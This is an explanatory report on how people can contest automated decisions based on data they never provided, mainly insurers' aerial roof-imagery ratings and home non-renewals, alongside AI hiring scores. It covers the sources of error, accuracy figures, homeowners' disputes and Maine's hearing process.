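# Contesting AI judgments built from data the affected person never provided or saw

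## What does it mean to be judged on data you never gave or saw?

Insurers, lenders, employers and government agencies make many decisions about people using data those people did not supply. The data comes from aircraft and satellites, websites, companies that sell records, and statistical models that estimate traits nobody has observed. Contestability is the ability to challenge such a decision, and the data behind it, by appealing to someone who can change the result.

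In late 2024, Liberty Mutual told Karen and Tony Hoover of San Francisco that it would not renew their home insurance because aerial images showed moss, mildew, algae and mold on the roof. The roofer they hired found none of these, according to *Insurer drops SF homeowners, citing aerial footage of roof that didn't exist*, a report by 7 On Your Side, the consumer desk of a local television station.

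A loan applicant usually knows some of the data she is judged on, because she enters her age, her marital status and the amount she wants to borrow herself, and can check them before she sends the form. But Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the lender also draws on its own databases, which may hold her transaction history, and on outside material such as public records and court judgments. A judgment on file may belong to a stranger with the same name. She would have no reason to suspect this, since she normally knows only the entries she made herself.

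### From record to outcome

These judgments follow much the same steps in every industry. They begin with a source record, such as a photograph, a web page, or a row in a database. Software or a person reads facts from the record, such as "roof stained", which are called extracted attributes. A model may also estimate things that nobody observed, such as a person's income or ethnicity, which are called inferred attributes. From these attributes, a model computes a score, a number that stands for risk or suitability. A decision rule, often just a threshold, turns the score into an outcome. An outcome that goes against the person, such as a refusal of credit or a higher price, is an adverse action. Another example is a non-renewal, when an insurer declines to continue a policy at the end of its term.

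Hiring offers a second example. In January 2026, two job applicants filed a class action in a California court, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, against a company whose software assesses candidates for large employers. They allege that Eightfold collects material about applicants from online sources, uses it to estimate their skills and characteristics, and ranks them from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success". They also allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before anyone has looked at their applications.

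| Step | A roof (illustration) | A job application (as the Eightfold plaintiffs describe it) |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | Aerial photograph | Social media profile, résumé database |
| Extracted attribute | "Moss on roof" | Past job titles, listed skills |
| Inferred attribute | Likely to leak soon | Likely attitudes and aptitudes |
| Score | Roof condition rating | 0 to 5 |
| Decision rule | Do not renew below a set rating | Review only high scores |
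| Outcome | Non-renewal | Rejection, often with no human reader |

Some judgments don't involve a score. For example, an underwriter, the employee who decides which risks an insurer will take on, can see a stain in a photograph and apply a guideline.

Freiesleben and colleagues put the last steps into symbols, and a simplified version shows where errors can occur. Let *x* be the true facts about a person and *x′* the facts on file. A model *m* uses the file to estimate a probability, such as the probability that she will repay a loan, and the lender approves if *m*(*x′*) > *t*, where *t* is the threshold. The file can be wrong, so that *x′* differs from *x*. The model can be wrong, so that *m*(*x*) is far from the true probability for someone with those facts. The lender can also set *t* at a level that is hard to defend, or feed the model facts it should not use. An error in the file changes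 the outcome only when *m*(*x*) and *m*(*x′*) fall on opposite sides of *t*, so a person may prove that her record is wrong and still be refused the loan.

### Three kinds of data

People may not notice when data about them is collected from a distance, as when an insurer uses aerial photographs of a roof. Insurers have practical reasons to prefer these to a visit. Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told McGlinchy (2025), in *Insurance companies using aerial imagery to determine if they'll renew home coverage*, that on-site inspection is invasive and can be dangerous for the inspector who climbs up. But a homeowner would probably notice an inspector on the roof. Tracy Gartenmann of Austin did not know that her insurer, Travelers, was looking at her house from above until it sent her an email that she took for a scam. The email included two grainy photographs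 and gave her two months to trim her trees or risk losing coverage.

Gartenmann at least received the pictures. In a California Assembly analysis of a bill on aerial inspection, the bill's author described homeowners "blindsided" by non-renewals based on images they had not known about and had no chance to review. According to a California Senate analysis, insurers in many cases denied policyholders access to the photographs. An owner in that position cannot correct anything before the insurer decides.

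Scraped, bought or linked data begins as a record that someone made for another purpose. A company copies a profile from a website, buys a purchase history, or matches a court judgment to a name. The person may well know the original record, since she wrote the profile or remembers the lawsuit, but she does not know that a company has put it into a file about her or what else is in the file. If she fixes a mistake in her profile, the old version can stay in the file.

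In *Consumer Protection* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that companies score consumers using hundreds of pieces of information, including purchases, and that consumers are generally unaware of how companies score them. No federal law expressly governs all such scores. GAO urged Congress to consider giving consumers the right to view and correct the underlying data, and it still listed the recommendation as open in 2026.

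Inferred data has no original to check it against. Eightfold's platform labels applicants "team player" or "introvert" before any human reviews the application, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). An applicant cannot know the label in advance, because it does not exist until the model computes it. Even if she obtains a copy, she cannot check it the way a homeowner can check a photograph against the roof, and it is far from obvious what document would prove that she is not an introvert. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does at least treat an inference about an identifiable person as personal data, whether or not she supplied anything that went into it.

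For all three kinds, a right to see the data after the decision is less useful than a right to see it before. US lawmakers made a similar point long before machine learning. The Eightfold plaintiffs quote a 1969 Senate report on the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal statute on credit files and background reports. The senators wrote that a person who does not know he lost credit, insurance or a job because of a report has no opportunity to "tell his side of the story".

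### Explanation, recourse, correction and appeal

Alaina Callahan, who lives outside Houston, told McGlinchy that in March 2025 her insurer required her to replace her roof to keep her coverage. Her roof was five years old and in good condition. Several different things might have helped her, and discussions of automated decisions often fail to distinguish them.

An explanation is an account of why a model or decision-maker reached a result. Callahan had a rudimentary one, that the insurer thought the roof was bad. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that most rules on automated decisions require nothing more than an explanation. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has a reason, but she cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce counter-evidence. In his terms, an explanation answers "why this decision?", but someone contesting the decision needs to find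 out whether it was correct. The organization also chooses what goes into the explanation, which matters if the organization made the mistake.

Recourse is the set of actions a person could take to get a better result. Researchers have developed mathematical methods, known as algorithmic recourse, for computing such actions from a model. Insurance has an older and simpler form called a cure, in which the owner keeps her coverage by fixing the condition the insurer objects to within a set time. Gartenmann's insurer gave her two months to trim her trees, which was a reasonable cure if the branches really did threaten the roof. Callahan's insurer also offered a cure, but it required her to buy a roof she did not need.

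The trouble in her case is that recourse assumes the decision was sound. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as changing both the decision and the truth about the person: an applicant who pays off her debts becomes someone who will repay the loan, and the lender then approves it. A person who contests a decision believes that the truth is already in her favor and that only the decision has to change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also distinguish the two by time, since recourse aims at a future decision and contesting at a past one. They add that recourse supposes a cooperative relationship in which the person accepts the decision as sound, whereas a person who contests it suspects that something went wrong, and the company may prefer that she not find it.

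Correcting a record does not by itself oblige anyone to reconsider the decision based on it. For Callahan, correction would have meant replacing whatever entry described a failing roof with one that described a sound roof. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that after *Nowak*, an EU Court of Justice ruling about a candidate's exam script, the right to rectification covers errors in the record of an assessment but not the assessment itself.

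In an appeal, a person asks someone with authority to change a decision. Even if the appeal succeeds, the faulty entry can stay in the data and reach the next company that buys it, so she may need to have the entry corrected as well. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They think the lower standard, a serious possibility of error, is the right one for deciding whether a person is able to contest at all. They also note that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, but the individual has to detect the error in her own case.

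Their definition of contestability is narrower than the one given at the start. They mean giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, and they assume that a legal route for doing so exists. That is a sensible way to isolate what explanations contribute, but the broader definition is more useful here because the legal route is part of the problem for the homeowner or job applicant.

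### Four grounds for a challenge

The simplest ground for contesting a judgment is that the data describes someone else. Consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile credit files and background reports, can match records to the wrong people when they share common names, as GAO's *Consumer Reporting Agencies* describes. Similar errors happen with houses. McGlinchy found a case in Texas in which a homeowner lost coverage after the insurer looked at the wrong image. A judgment based on a record of another person or property is invalid, however good the model. The error is usually easy to prove for anyone who can see the record.

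A record can also be about the right person but contain a wrong or outdated fact. The mistake may come from how someone reads the record. Reporters for The Standard's *Roof wars* spoke with more than 25 homeowners who had received non-renewal notices, most of them around San Francisco Bay, and found insurers citing roof damage that did not exist, often with low-resolution images that highlighted discolored pixels and shadows. Huang and Grote imagine a bank refusing Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. That ratio might result from a clerical error, a wrong formula, or figures that no longer reflect her finances. In any of these cases, she has a legitimate claim to have the refusal withdrawn.

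An unsound inference is harder to show, because every fact in the file may be right. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The inference is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But it doesn't apply to Yaojun, who has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. To point this out, he has to know about diet, anemia and his own illness, and that the model based its prediction on his diet.

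Other unsound inferences cannot be detected from a person's own record, because finding them takes a comparison across many people. GAO cites a study of a health score that rated Black patients as lower risk than White patients with the same health care needs, and so predicted that they had less need for a care management program. Huang and Grote note that one reason such scores go wrong is that developers use health costs as a stand-in for health needs.

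The remaining ground for objecting is that the rule should not use the fact at all, even if the fact is true and the prediction accurate. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. The complaint in his case was that employers screened candidates for low-skill service jobs with personality tests that had no bearing on the work and shut out people with certain mental health conditions. That objection would hold even if all his answers had been recorded correctly. A rule can also use a forbidden fact through a substitute, as when a ZIP code stands in for race in a segregated city. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections out of their formal account. Their account holds decision-makers to their own standards, so a lender whose standards are the problem would pass.

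Callahan asked to see the images behind her insurer's demand but never got them, so she could not tell what grounds she had for contesting it. The photograph might have shown a neighbor's house, her own house with its previous roof, or a shadow that software mistook for damage. A dated invoice from the roofer would help if the photograph was old, but not if it showed the wrong house.

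## How does an aerial photograph become a lost insurance policy?

The mistake by Callahan's insurer could have arisen at any of several steps. A company photographs the house, software finds the house in the picture and grades the roof, and the insurer acts on the grade. Each step can introduce different errors, and an owner can spot some of them much more easily than others.

### Why insurers look from above

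Insurers rarely inspect the houses they already cover. Verisk, a data company that sells roof reports to insurers, says in *Capturing the flavors of roof risk with reliable data* that renewals make up 90 percent of home insurance business, but only 10 percent of properties get an inspection. Without aerial photographs, then, most homes would get no inspection at all, and a roof could wear out over many years without the insurer knowing. US roof claims exceeded $30 billion in 2024, more than a quarter of the value of residential claims, according to an article Verisk sponsored in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management.

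Owners also leave out details about their property, or don't know them. Computer models search the images for undeclared swimming pools and trampolines, according to HousingWire's *Insurance companies rely on aerial images to ditch risky properties*. CAPE Analytics, a roof-rating company that Moody's owns, estimates a roof's age by comparing old and new images to find when the owner replaced it. CAPE argues that homeowners and agents give insurers inaccurate roof ages. Verisk says that inspectors who stay on the ground often overlook pooling water and missing materials.

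Insurers argue that aerial images let them survey a large area without sending anyone from house to house, and that the savings hold down premiums (McGlinchy, 2025, *In Texas, insurers are watching your home from above*). The California Assembly Committee on Insurance, in *Residential property insurance images* (2026), accepts that reasonably conducted aerial inspections could in theory reduce costs, and that they spare inspectors from climbing onto roofs. In a survey by the Insurance Research Council, an industry research group, nine in ten homeowners saw at least one benefit in the use of aerial images, though only 60 percent knew that insurers used them.

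These are good reasons for looking at roofs from above, but they don't show how far an insurer should rely on the photograph when deciding to drop a customer.

### Taking the picture

Most insurers have no need to fly anything themselves because they can buy images that other companies take from satellites, airplanes, drones and high-altitude balloons. Travelers told McGlinchy that it does not use drones when writing policies, and State Farm told Texas regulators that it does not survey properties with them. In 2016 the National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), an industry body that fights fraud, set up a consortium to photograph the country for insurers. Vexcel, which has run the program since 2017 and has now absorbed it, says its data serves more than 90 percent of US property insurance providers. HousingWire reports that the program covers 99 percent of the US population.

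The resolution of an aerial image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Vexcel and Verisk sell images at 7.5 and 15 centimeters. CoreLogic (2019), another property-data company, gave a resolution of 1 inch, or 2.5 centimeters, for drone images. A roof of 150 square meters fills about 6,700 pixels at 15 centimeters, 27,000 at 7.5, and more than 230,000 in the drone image. One missing tab from an ordinary asphalt shingle, roughly 30 by 13 centimeters, takes up about two pixels at 15 centimeters and seven at 7.5. At those sizes, software can hardly identify the gap from its shape and has to rely on color and contrast, which also change with shade, dirt and moisture.

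The interval between flights matters as much as the sharpness of the images. NICB (2018) planned to photograph the whole country at 15 centimeters, and the 150 largest metropolitan areas at 5 centimeters, with annual updates. But insurers have acted on older images. A former Farmers agent told the Wall Street Journal that the company was dropping customers over images two or three years old, according to the Committee on Insurance. If an owner replaces her roof after the plane has passed, the insurer's file keeps showing the old roof until someone buys a newer image. Insurers can catch this error themselves because Vexcel timestamps its images. Some regulators have begun to set expectations about image age.

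Even a recent image can mislead if it shows a temporary condition. *Residential property insurance images* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a San Francisco resident whose insurer objected to water pooling on her roof. A plane or satellite had photographed the roof immediately after a rainstorm.

### Finding the right building

To match an insured address to an aerial image, which has only coordinates, software looks up the parcel of land, finds the building on it, and lays a stored outline of that building over the image. The match can be ambiguous even if the map is perfect. In slides for actuaries, CAPE Analytics (2021) noted that one structure can hold several insured risks and one risk can include several structures. An example of the first would be a row of townhouses under a single roof, where one owner's worn section could count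 against the neighbors. A house with a garage and a barn would be an example of the second.

The outline may also sit slightly off the building, so that the software grades a strip of lawn or part of the house next door. *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (2024) measured this misalignment for 21,619 building outlines in drone imagery from nine US disasters. *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024) lists causes including errors in the satellite images from which people drew the outlines, noise in the drone's GPS, and faults in stitching photographs together.

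*Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (2025) reports an experiment after Hurricanes Debby and Helene that ran the same damage model twice on the same images, first with the building outlines as supplied and then with 46 of them corrected by hand. The supplied outlines were off by 31 pixels on average. The two runs gave different damage labels for 18 of the 46 buildings (39.1 percent). Because the model and images were the same in both runs, the change in outlines alone accounts for the difference. The sample is small, though, and drone crews working after a hurricane probably have less control over alignment than routine survey flights do.

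Sometimes the insurer has the wrong house. The privacy committee cites a Monterey County resident who received a non-renewal notice based on pictures of a neighbor's property. The software is not always at fault. In the Texas wrong-image case, which concerned a year-old roof in Austin, Nationwide later told state regulators that an underwriter had opened the wrong aerial report, McGlinchy found.

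### Grading the roof

Once the software has outlined the roof, it has to judge the roof's condition. *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (2026) describes one method, using aerial images of the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri. One model marks which pixels belong to the roof. A second labels each roof pixel as intact, partially damaged, severely damaged, covered by a tarp, or in shadow. Dividing the damaged pixels by all the roof pixels gives a damage ratio, so a roof of 6,700 pixels with 670 damaged ones would score 10 percent. Shadow needs its own label because the model would otherwise have to call a dark patch either sound or damaged. Other obstacles listed in the paper are varying roof colors, trees, and roofs that resemble the ground around them.

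Commercial systems check for gradual wear as well as storm damage. Nearmap, which flies its own survey planes, detects rust, staining, ponding, repairs and missing tiles, and combines them into an overall score. It trained a recent version of its software on more than 1.7 million examples, according to Rupawala and Zawacki (2025) of the financial data company S&P Global. CAPE rates roofs on a scale from "Severe" to "Excellent". Verisk sells a Roof Condition Score, and The Standard also names Eagleview and LexisNexis as suppliers to insurers.

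CAPE Analytics (2025) says that more than 100 insurers have adopted its rating and that regulators in over 40 states have approved more than 300 filings that use it. McGlinchy found that CAPE's customers make up at least 20 percent of the Texas home insurance market and include State Farm, the state's largest home insurer. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, reports on a broader survey that regulators in ten states required larger home insurers to answer. Of 194 companies, 91 were using advanced models in underwriting. Roof data and the detection of defects in images were among the most common inputs.

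Trees and shadows also cause problems for these systems. The same former Farmers agent described a house that the insurer flagged for overhanging branches that were actually shadows. Where trees or shade hide the roof, CAPE can return a rating of "unknown", though it says its 2025 version does so less often. An "unknown" rating can still cost owners money if the insurer counts missing information against them. Indiana insurance regulators asked Allstate, whose subsidiaries score roof condition and tree overhang, whether it was fair to penalize customers because trees blocked the view.

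Solar panels pose a similar risk. If the software fails to recognize a panel, it grades a roof with an unidentified dark rectangle on it. Betterview, another supplier of roof analysis, reported in 2022 that its software missed the panels on about 6 percent of the properties that had them.

Algae can discolor shingles that still keep the rain out. The extracted attribute "roof stained" is then true, but the inference that the roof is likely to fail is wrong. Several state regulators have warned insurers against dropping people over such cosmetic flaws, according to Carrier Management's *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026). If an owner sends a photograph to prove that her roof is not leaking, she does not refute the stain, and an insurer that considers a stain enough reason to drop her can reply that its record is accurate.

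### How accurate are the grades?

Betterview (2022) published precision and recall figures for each defect its software looks for. Precision is the share of the software's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. Half of the images used to test each model showed the defect and half did not, so the rate at which the software flagged roofs without the defect can be calculated from these figures. For missing shingles, the software would flag 90 of 100 roofs with the defect. Since 90 percent of its flags are correct, it would also flag 10 of 100 roofs without it.

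| Condition | Precision | Recall | Properties without the condition that the software flags (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural damage | 98% | 92% | 2% |
| Missing shingles | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Overhanging branches | 86% | 92% | 15% |
| Staining | 85% | 98% | 17% |
| Worn shingles | 85% | 97% | 17% |
| Debris on roof | 79% | 68% | 18% |

Betterview checked the software against trained staff who examined the images on a screen and did not climb the roofs. The figures therefore measure how often the software agrees with a careful person looking at a picture. If a shadow fools both, the test counts the flag as correct. The test also cannot detect that a picture is out of date or shows the wrong address. The figures are several years old, and Betterview said it routinely improved its models, so current software may well do better on the same kind of test.

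CAPE Analytics has tested its ratings against insurance claims, which avoids some of these problems. Its *CAPE Roof Condition Rating* describes a study of 20 million insurance records and 700,000 claims that compared loss ratios, meaning claims paid as a share of premiums. Roofs rated "Severe" had a loss ratio 49 percent higher than those rated "Excellent", and their loss ratio for wind damage alone was four times as high. The company sells the rating, but the study is still evidence that the grades are related to risk. However, it compares group averages, and a group can have far higher losses than another even if many of its roofs are sound. An owner whose roof is rated "Severe" therefore can't learn from the study whether the software has misread her house.

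There appears to be no public, independent study that sent inspectors to a random sample of graded houses and compared their findings with the software's. The closest evidence is CAPE's own manual for an older version of the software, which insurers were still using when McGlinchy obtained the manual. In it, CAPE acknowledged that on-site or drive-by inspections typically give more detail on minor defects and are certain to reflect the roof's current condition.

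Disaster research offers an indirect comparison. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) found that damage labels based on satellite and drone images of the same buildings differed in 29 to 36 percent of cases, and that the satellite labels tended to understate the damage. Images taken from a distance can therefore miss real defects as well as suggest false ones, which matters to both insurers and owners.

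Regulators may know more about insurers' models than the public does. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators work together, reviews the models on request, but under its *Model Review Manual* (2025) only regulators can read the reports. According to CAPE Analytics' *Regulatory Success*, once a state has approved a model that CAPE filed directly, insurers can refer to that filing in their own filings.

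### From grade to decision

Depending on its underwriting guideline, the insurer may respond to the grade by renewing the policy, raising the price, asking for repairs, or dropping the policy. CoreLogic's slides describe software that sorts houses into those that need no inspection, those that an employee can check from images, and those that need a visit. The cutoffs an insurer chooses can affect many homes. Verisk rates 38 percent of US homes as having roofs in moderate to poor condition, with loss costs about 60 percent higher than those of homes with good roofs, according to Carrier Management's *How data driven roof insights are helping carriers better manage property risk*.

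Insurers differ on how much they leave to software. Liberty Mutual told The Standard that it does not automate underwriting decisions and that a person reviews each case. In Gaffney's survey, about half of the underwriting models worked automatically, while the rest assisted employees. The survey counted all kinds of underwriting models, including some that only verify policy details, so it doesn't show that insurers automate half of their non-renewals.

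The value of a human check as a safeguard depends on how many wrong flags reach the reviewer. In an invented example, an insurer screens 100,000 houses, of which 4,000, or 4 percent, have a real defect. The system correctly flags 90 percent of the defective houses, or 3,600, and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 96,000, or 2,880. So 44 percent of the 6,480 flags are wrong, even though the system cleared 97 percent of the sound houses. The share is this high because there are 24 sound houses for every defective one.

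A reviewer who removes half the wrong flags and no correct ones would leave 3,600 correct flags and 1,440 wrong ones, so 29 percent of the owners who receive a notice would still have nothing wrong with their roofs. To bring that share down to 5 percent, the reviewer would have to catch about 93 percent of the wrong flags.

The assumed 3 percent may be too low. At the 10 percent that Betterview's figures imply for missing shingles, the system would produce 9,600 wrong flags and 3,600 correct ones, so nearly three in four would be wrong. An insurer can reduce that share by acting only on several defects together, or only on high-confidence flags, but it will then miss more of the bad roofs. Flags for common conditions are also more likely to be correct than flags for rare ones. If 40 percent of roofs were stained, most flags for staining would be correct, although many of those stains would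 be harmless.

The reviewer's view of the house is limited too. She can often recognize a shadow, and she can check whether the house in the picture matches the address. But she can't tell from the photograph whether the owner replaced the roof last spring, or whether a dark streak is algae or rot.

A visit would settle most of these doubts, and insurers could still keep some of what they save by using images. In the invented example, inspecting every flagged house would take 6,480 visits, or 6.5 percent of all the houses. That is less than the 10 percent of properties that insurers already inspect, by Verisk's estimate. With the higher rate of wrong flags, the share would be 13 percent, which is a real expense but far less than visiting every house. The insurers' argument about frequency is a good reason to screen every roof from the air, but a much weaker reason to skip the visit once the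 screening has found something.

### The notice

In California, an insurer must send notice of non-renewal at least 75 days before the policy expires and give its specific reasons. Those reasons could often be detailed. Nearmap's *Roof Condition* advertises an assessment that marks the problem on the image and reports the area affected, the percentage of the roof damaged, and the software's confidence level. CAPE supplies a code for the defect behind each rating.

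Some owners receive little of this detail. Evan Phillippe of Alameda, who climbs to his roof every year to hang holiday lights, received a letter from Liberty Mutual citing "algae/mildew/mold/moss", The Standard reported. An owner in Oakland got no details. Neither notice would help the owner find a mistake in the insurer's file.

The Austin homeowner whom Nationwide dropped over the wrong report learned of the decision from a bill rather than a notice. The mortgage company had charged $156 for the month the house had gone without insurance.

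## What happened when homeowners disputed the images?

Most of the homeowners whose disputes over aerial images reached the news began by hiring a roofer to inspect the roof, but a clean report did not reliably settle the dispute. Insurers sometimes backed down, but they also left appeals unanswered, or accepted that the roof was sound and then refused to renew for another reason. These accounts come mainly from consumer reporters at local television stations, who tend to hear from people with a grievance. Insurers seldom discussed individual customers, so the accounts give much more of the owners' side.

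### Damage that roofers could not find

In November 2024, Liberty Mutual sent the Hoovers a non-renewal letter for their Victorian house in San Francisco, which it had insured since 1976. Unlike Callahan in Texas, they received the aerial photographs, which appeared to come from Google Earth and showed the whole roof from above. Karen Hoover could see no discoloration on it. The couple hired a roofing company, whose inspector told them the roof would last another 20 years. He wrote a report with more than a dozen photographs, including close-ups of clean shingles, and the Hoovers sent it to Liberty Mutual with an appeal.

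*‘Mold, algae’: Insurer drops SF homeowners, citing aerial footage of roof* reports that the homeowners heard nothing for three weeks. Stephanie Sierra's team at 7 On Your Side then contacted the insurer's chief executive. His staff replied that inspections had long been standard in underwriting and could include "plane-derived aerial reviews". The company reissued the policy within an hour of the team's follow-up questions.

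The roofer's report had been with Liberty Mutual for weeks by then, so new evidence can't explain the reversal. Perhaps nobody had read the appeal, or someone had read it but saw no need to act until a journalist called. The insurer also dropped the family's other house, across the street, over the same roof problems. Tony Hoover said it gave them no option to fix anything there.

Kathryn Kathman, a San Francisco teacher, had sent the same insurer similar evidence earlier that year and lost. Liberty Mutual dropped her in May 2024, citing algae and mold in aerial footage. An inspector checked her roof and chimney and found no major problems. Over three months she spent $42,000 on the property, including a new electric heating and cooling system bought with a loan. She said Liberty Mutual then told her that the roof was fine but her photographs were in the wrong format. She resent them in another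 format and offered to supply an inspection report every year, but the company still refused. When Sierra (2024) asked about the format problem for *SF homeowner spent $42K to appeal Liberty Mutual's non-renewal*, the insurer declined to discuss individual customers.

Only the Hoovers kept their insurance, although both owners had clean roof inspections. The most visible difference between the two cases is that a reporter was calling the company while the Hoovers' appeal was open.

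AAA dropped Susan Gadoua, who lives on a farm in Penngrove, north of San Francisco, after insuring her for more than 30 years. She had spent $44,000 on protecting the house against fire, including a new roof. AAA gave more than a dozen reasons, mainly cardboard that she had been using in a project to fireproof the yard. Other reasons cited things that she said had never been there, such as extra tires and vehicles. ABC7 News reported that the insurer had relied on Google Earth images that were two years old. Gadoua had finished the yard by the time AAA's letter arrived, and she invited the company to come and look. It declined, but she kept disputing the decision until it reinstated her policy.

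An outdated image is probably the easiest error for an owner to prove, but Gadoua still had to fight for a result that a single visit could have produced.

### Solar panels in Fairfield

Liberty Mutual had insured Janice and Anthony Coleman of Fairfield, California, for about 20 years when it sent them a non-renewal notice. The notice stated that an image from space showed their roof in poor condition, with moss, mildew, algae and mold. The company enclosed a picture, but Black Enterprise's *How satellite photos could cause the loss of home insurance* reported that Janice Coleman could not tell which area of it the insurer meant, which made the claim harder to rebut. The couple concluded that software had mistaken their solar panels for growth.

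That is plausible, since roof-grading software sometimes fails to recognize solar panels, but neither the insurer nor any outside expert confirmed it. The Colemans hired a roofer to show that the roof was sound. According to Ming and Wing, in *California homeowner’s insurance policy canceled because of photo taken from space*, Liberty Mutual did not reverse its decision and told the reporters it did not publicly discuss individual underwriting decisions. Coverage ended on September 5, and the couple found another insurer at a higher price.

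If the Colemans were right about the panels, the roofer's report could show that their roof was in good shape, but not where the insurer had misread the image. For that, they needed to know which dark patch the insurer had classed as growth. A mark on the image would have helped if it identified a specific area. Olivia Rivera Ochoa of Castro Valley received an image with a red arrow pointing to the side of her house and a report of a "debris hazard" that was "not on roof". Sierra reported that when she asked about the arrow, Liberty Mutual told her it was not supposed to specify an area. She spent more than a month on the phone and sent pictures, but the company wrote that its decision stood. She then appealed with more photographs, taken all around the house.

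Anthony Coleman believed that the insurer was using the technology to shed customers in California. Kathman had heard that the company was "not doing any more policies in California". Karl Susman, an insurance broker, told Ming and Wing that insurers in the state were losing a lot of money and looking for reasons to drop people. If the photograph is only a pretext, disproving it does not address the insurer's real reason for dropping the owner.

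The evidence for this is thin, consisting of customers' memories of phone calls and one broker's general view. Liberty Mutual did reissue the Hoovers' policy, though possibly to avoid bad publicity. A court may examine the question more closely in a class action that Maria Badin, a San Diego policyholder, filed in early 2025. She alleges that Liberty Mutual falsely reported algae, mildew or mold after flawed aerial inspections, according to *New class action lawsuit alleges Liberty Mutual wrongfully denied policy renewals*, a press release from her lawyers, Singleton Schreiber.

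### Stains that really were there

Nationwide emailed Elizabeth Davis, a customer, that "imagery data" from another company had raised concerns, and that to stay insured she had to repair or replace her roof because of "natural discoloration and streaking". Davis did not deny that the roof was discolored, but she could tell that the picture was more than a year old because it did not show a trampoline her family had put in the backyard a year earlier. These details come from *How some home insurers use aerial imagery to determine coverage*, a Washington television report that the consumer group United Policyholders posted on its website.

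Davis hired a company to inspect the roof. The inspectors found one broken shingle and some bolts that needed sealing. She asked Nationwide to approve those repairs and paid for them, but then learned that the insurer still wanted her to deal with the discoloration. Nationwide did not respond to the station.

The age of the image did not help her much, since the streaks were still there. The insurer's concern also had some basis, because Davis said the family had known when they moved in that the roof would need replacing within a few years. A better photograph could not have resolved the disagreement, which was over whether a stain on a roof that an inspector had just examined justified demanding the work now.

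Terry Erickson of Spencerport, New York, received much the same email from Nationwide shortly before Christmas, according to News10NBC's *Insurance company uses satellite photo to demand repairs to customer’s Spencerport home*. Arrows on a satellite photograph marked discolored and streaked areas, so she at least knew which parts of the roof the insurer meant. Her house stands among trees, and the roof gets little sun.

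United Policyholders' *Insurance re-underwriting is on the rise in California* describes a State Farm customer in California who paid $500 to have the roof washed, despite worrying that this could damage the shingles, and kept the policy. In the same account, Michelle Meyers, a lawyer in the Badin case, said some Liberty Mutual customers had their roofs power-washed and the company still refused to renew. When customers challenged the company's reports, she said, it sent them an "engineering report" with more aerial photographs.

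### Six weeks to cut the branches

Lynne Schueler of Topsfield, Massachusetts, did not dispute what the insurer's photograph showed. She received an email with an aerial image of her house, taken when her car was not in the driveway, and a warning that she would lose her coverage unless she removed the branches hanging over the roof within about six weeks. She had been with the company for 12 years without a claim, and she worried about her mortgage as well as the insurance, according to CBS News' *Insurance companies using drones to inspect homes without alerting owners*.

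A tree company did the work in time for $1,200, and the insurer renewed the policy for another year. The insurer can photograph the house again before the next renewal without telling her.

Schueler objected to the surprise and to how little time she had. The insurer had the facts right, told her what to change, and kept its word when she changed it. *The truth about your roof* (Massachusetts Division of Insurance, 2024) explains that the state allows insurers to view or inspect the homes they cover, so surprise alone probably gave her no legal ground. Bob Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, told CBS News that remote viewing helped owners prevent losses, and Schueler's branches were a reasonably good example. Still, a homeowner who could not find a tree company within six weeks, or did not have $1,200, would have lost her coverage over a condition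 she was willing to fix.

Another Massachusetts homeowner, whom Boston 25 News identified only as J, received a letter from her insurer with a grainy black-and-white photograph that, she said, "could be our house, but you can't really tell". The insurer cited overhanging branches and said it could not determine the condition of her roof. She had eight trees cut within weeks, obtained pictures of the roof and kept the invoices. Part of the complaint against her was therefore that the insurer's image did not show the roof's condition, and she had to supply the missing evidence herself.

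### How a hearing works in Maine

In these disputes, the company that made the decision also judged the owner's evidence against it. In Maine, however, a homeowner whose insurer intends not to renew can request a hearing before the Superintendent of Insurance, the state's chief insurance regulator, under the Maine Legislature's *Hearing before Superintendent of Insurance*. The statute dates from 1973 and has no special rules for photographs.

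The procedure is fairly simple for the owner, according to the Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Cancellation/Nonrenewal Hearings FAQs*. Her request for a hearing, by phone, letter or fax, must reach the bureau within 30 days of when she receives the notice. She does not need a lawyer, and usually neither side has one. An underwriter or claims adjuster often represents the insurer. Hearings are by telephone. Once the bureau has scheduled a hearing, the insurer must keep the policy in force from the date of the request until the process ends.

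The insurer presents its case first, and the homeowner can question its representatives about their testimony and evidence. Then the homeowner presents her case, and they can question her. The formal rules of evidence do not apply. The hearing officer will generally admit whatever reasonable people would rely on in serious matters, so a homeowner can submit repair receipts, contracts and photographs. A roofer who can't attend can give a sworn written statement but must be available by phone in case the insurer wants to question him. The officer considers only the evidence on the record and mails both sides a written decision.

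If the owner wins, the insurer has to reinstate the policy or renew it on the same terms. If the insurer wins, the owner gets 14 more days of coverage to find a replacement. The owner can appeal the decision to the Superior Court within 30 days, but the appeal does not extend her coverage unless she separately obtains a stay.

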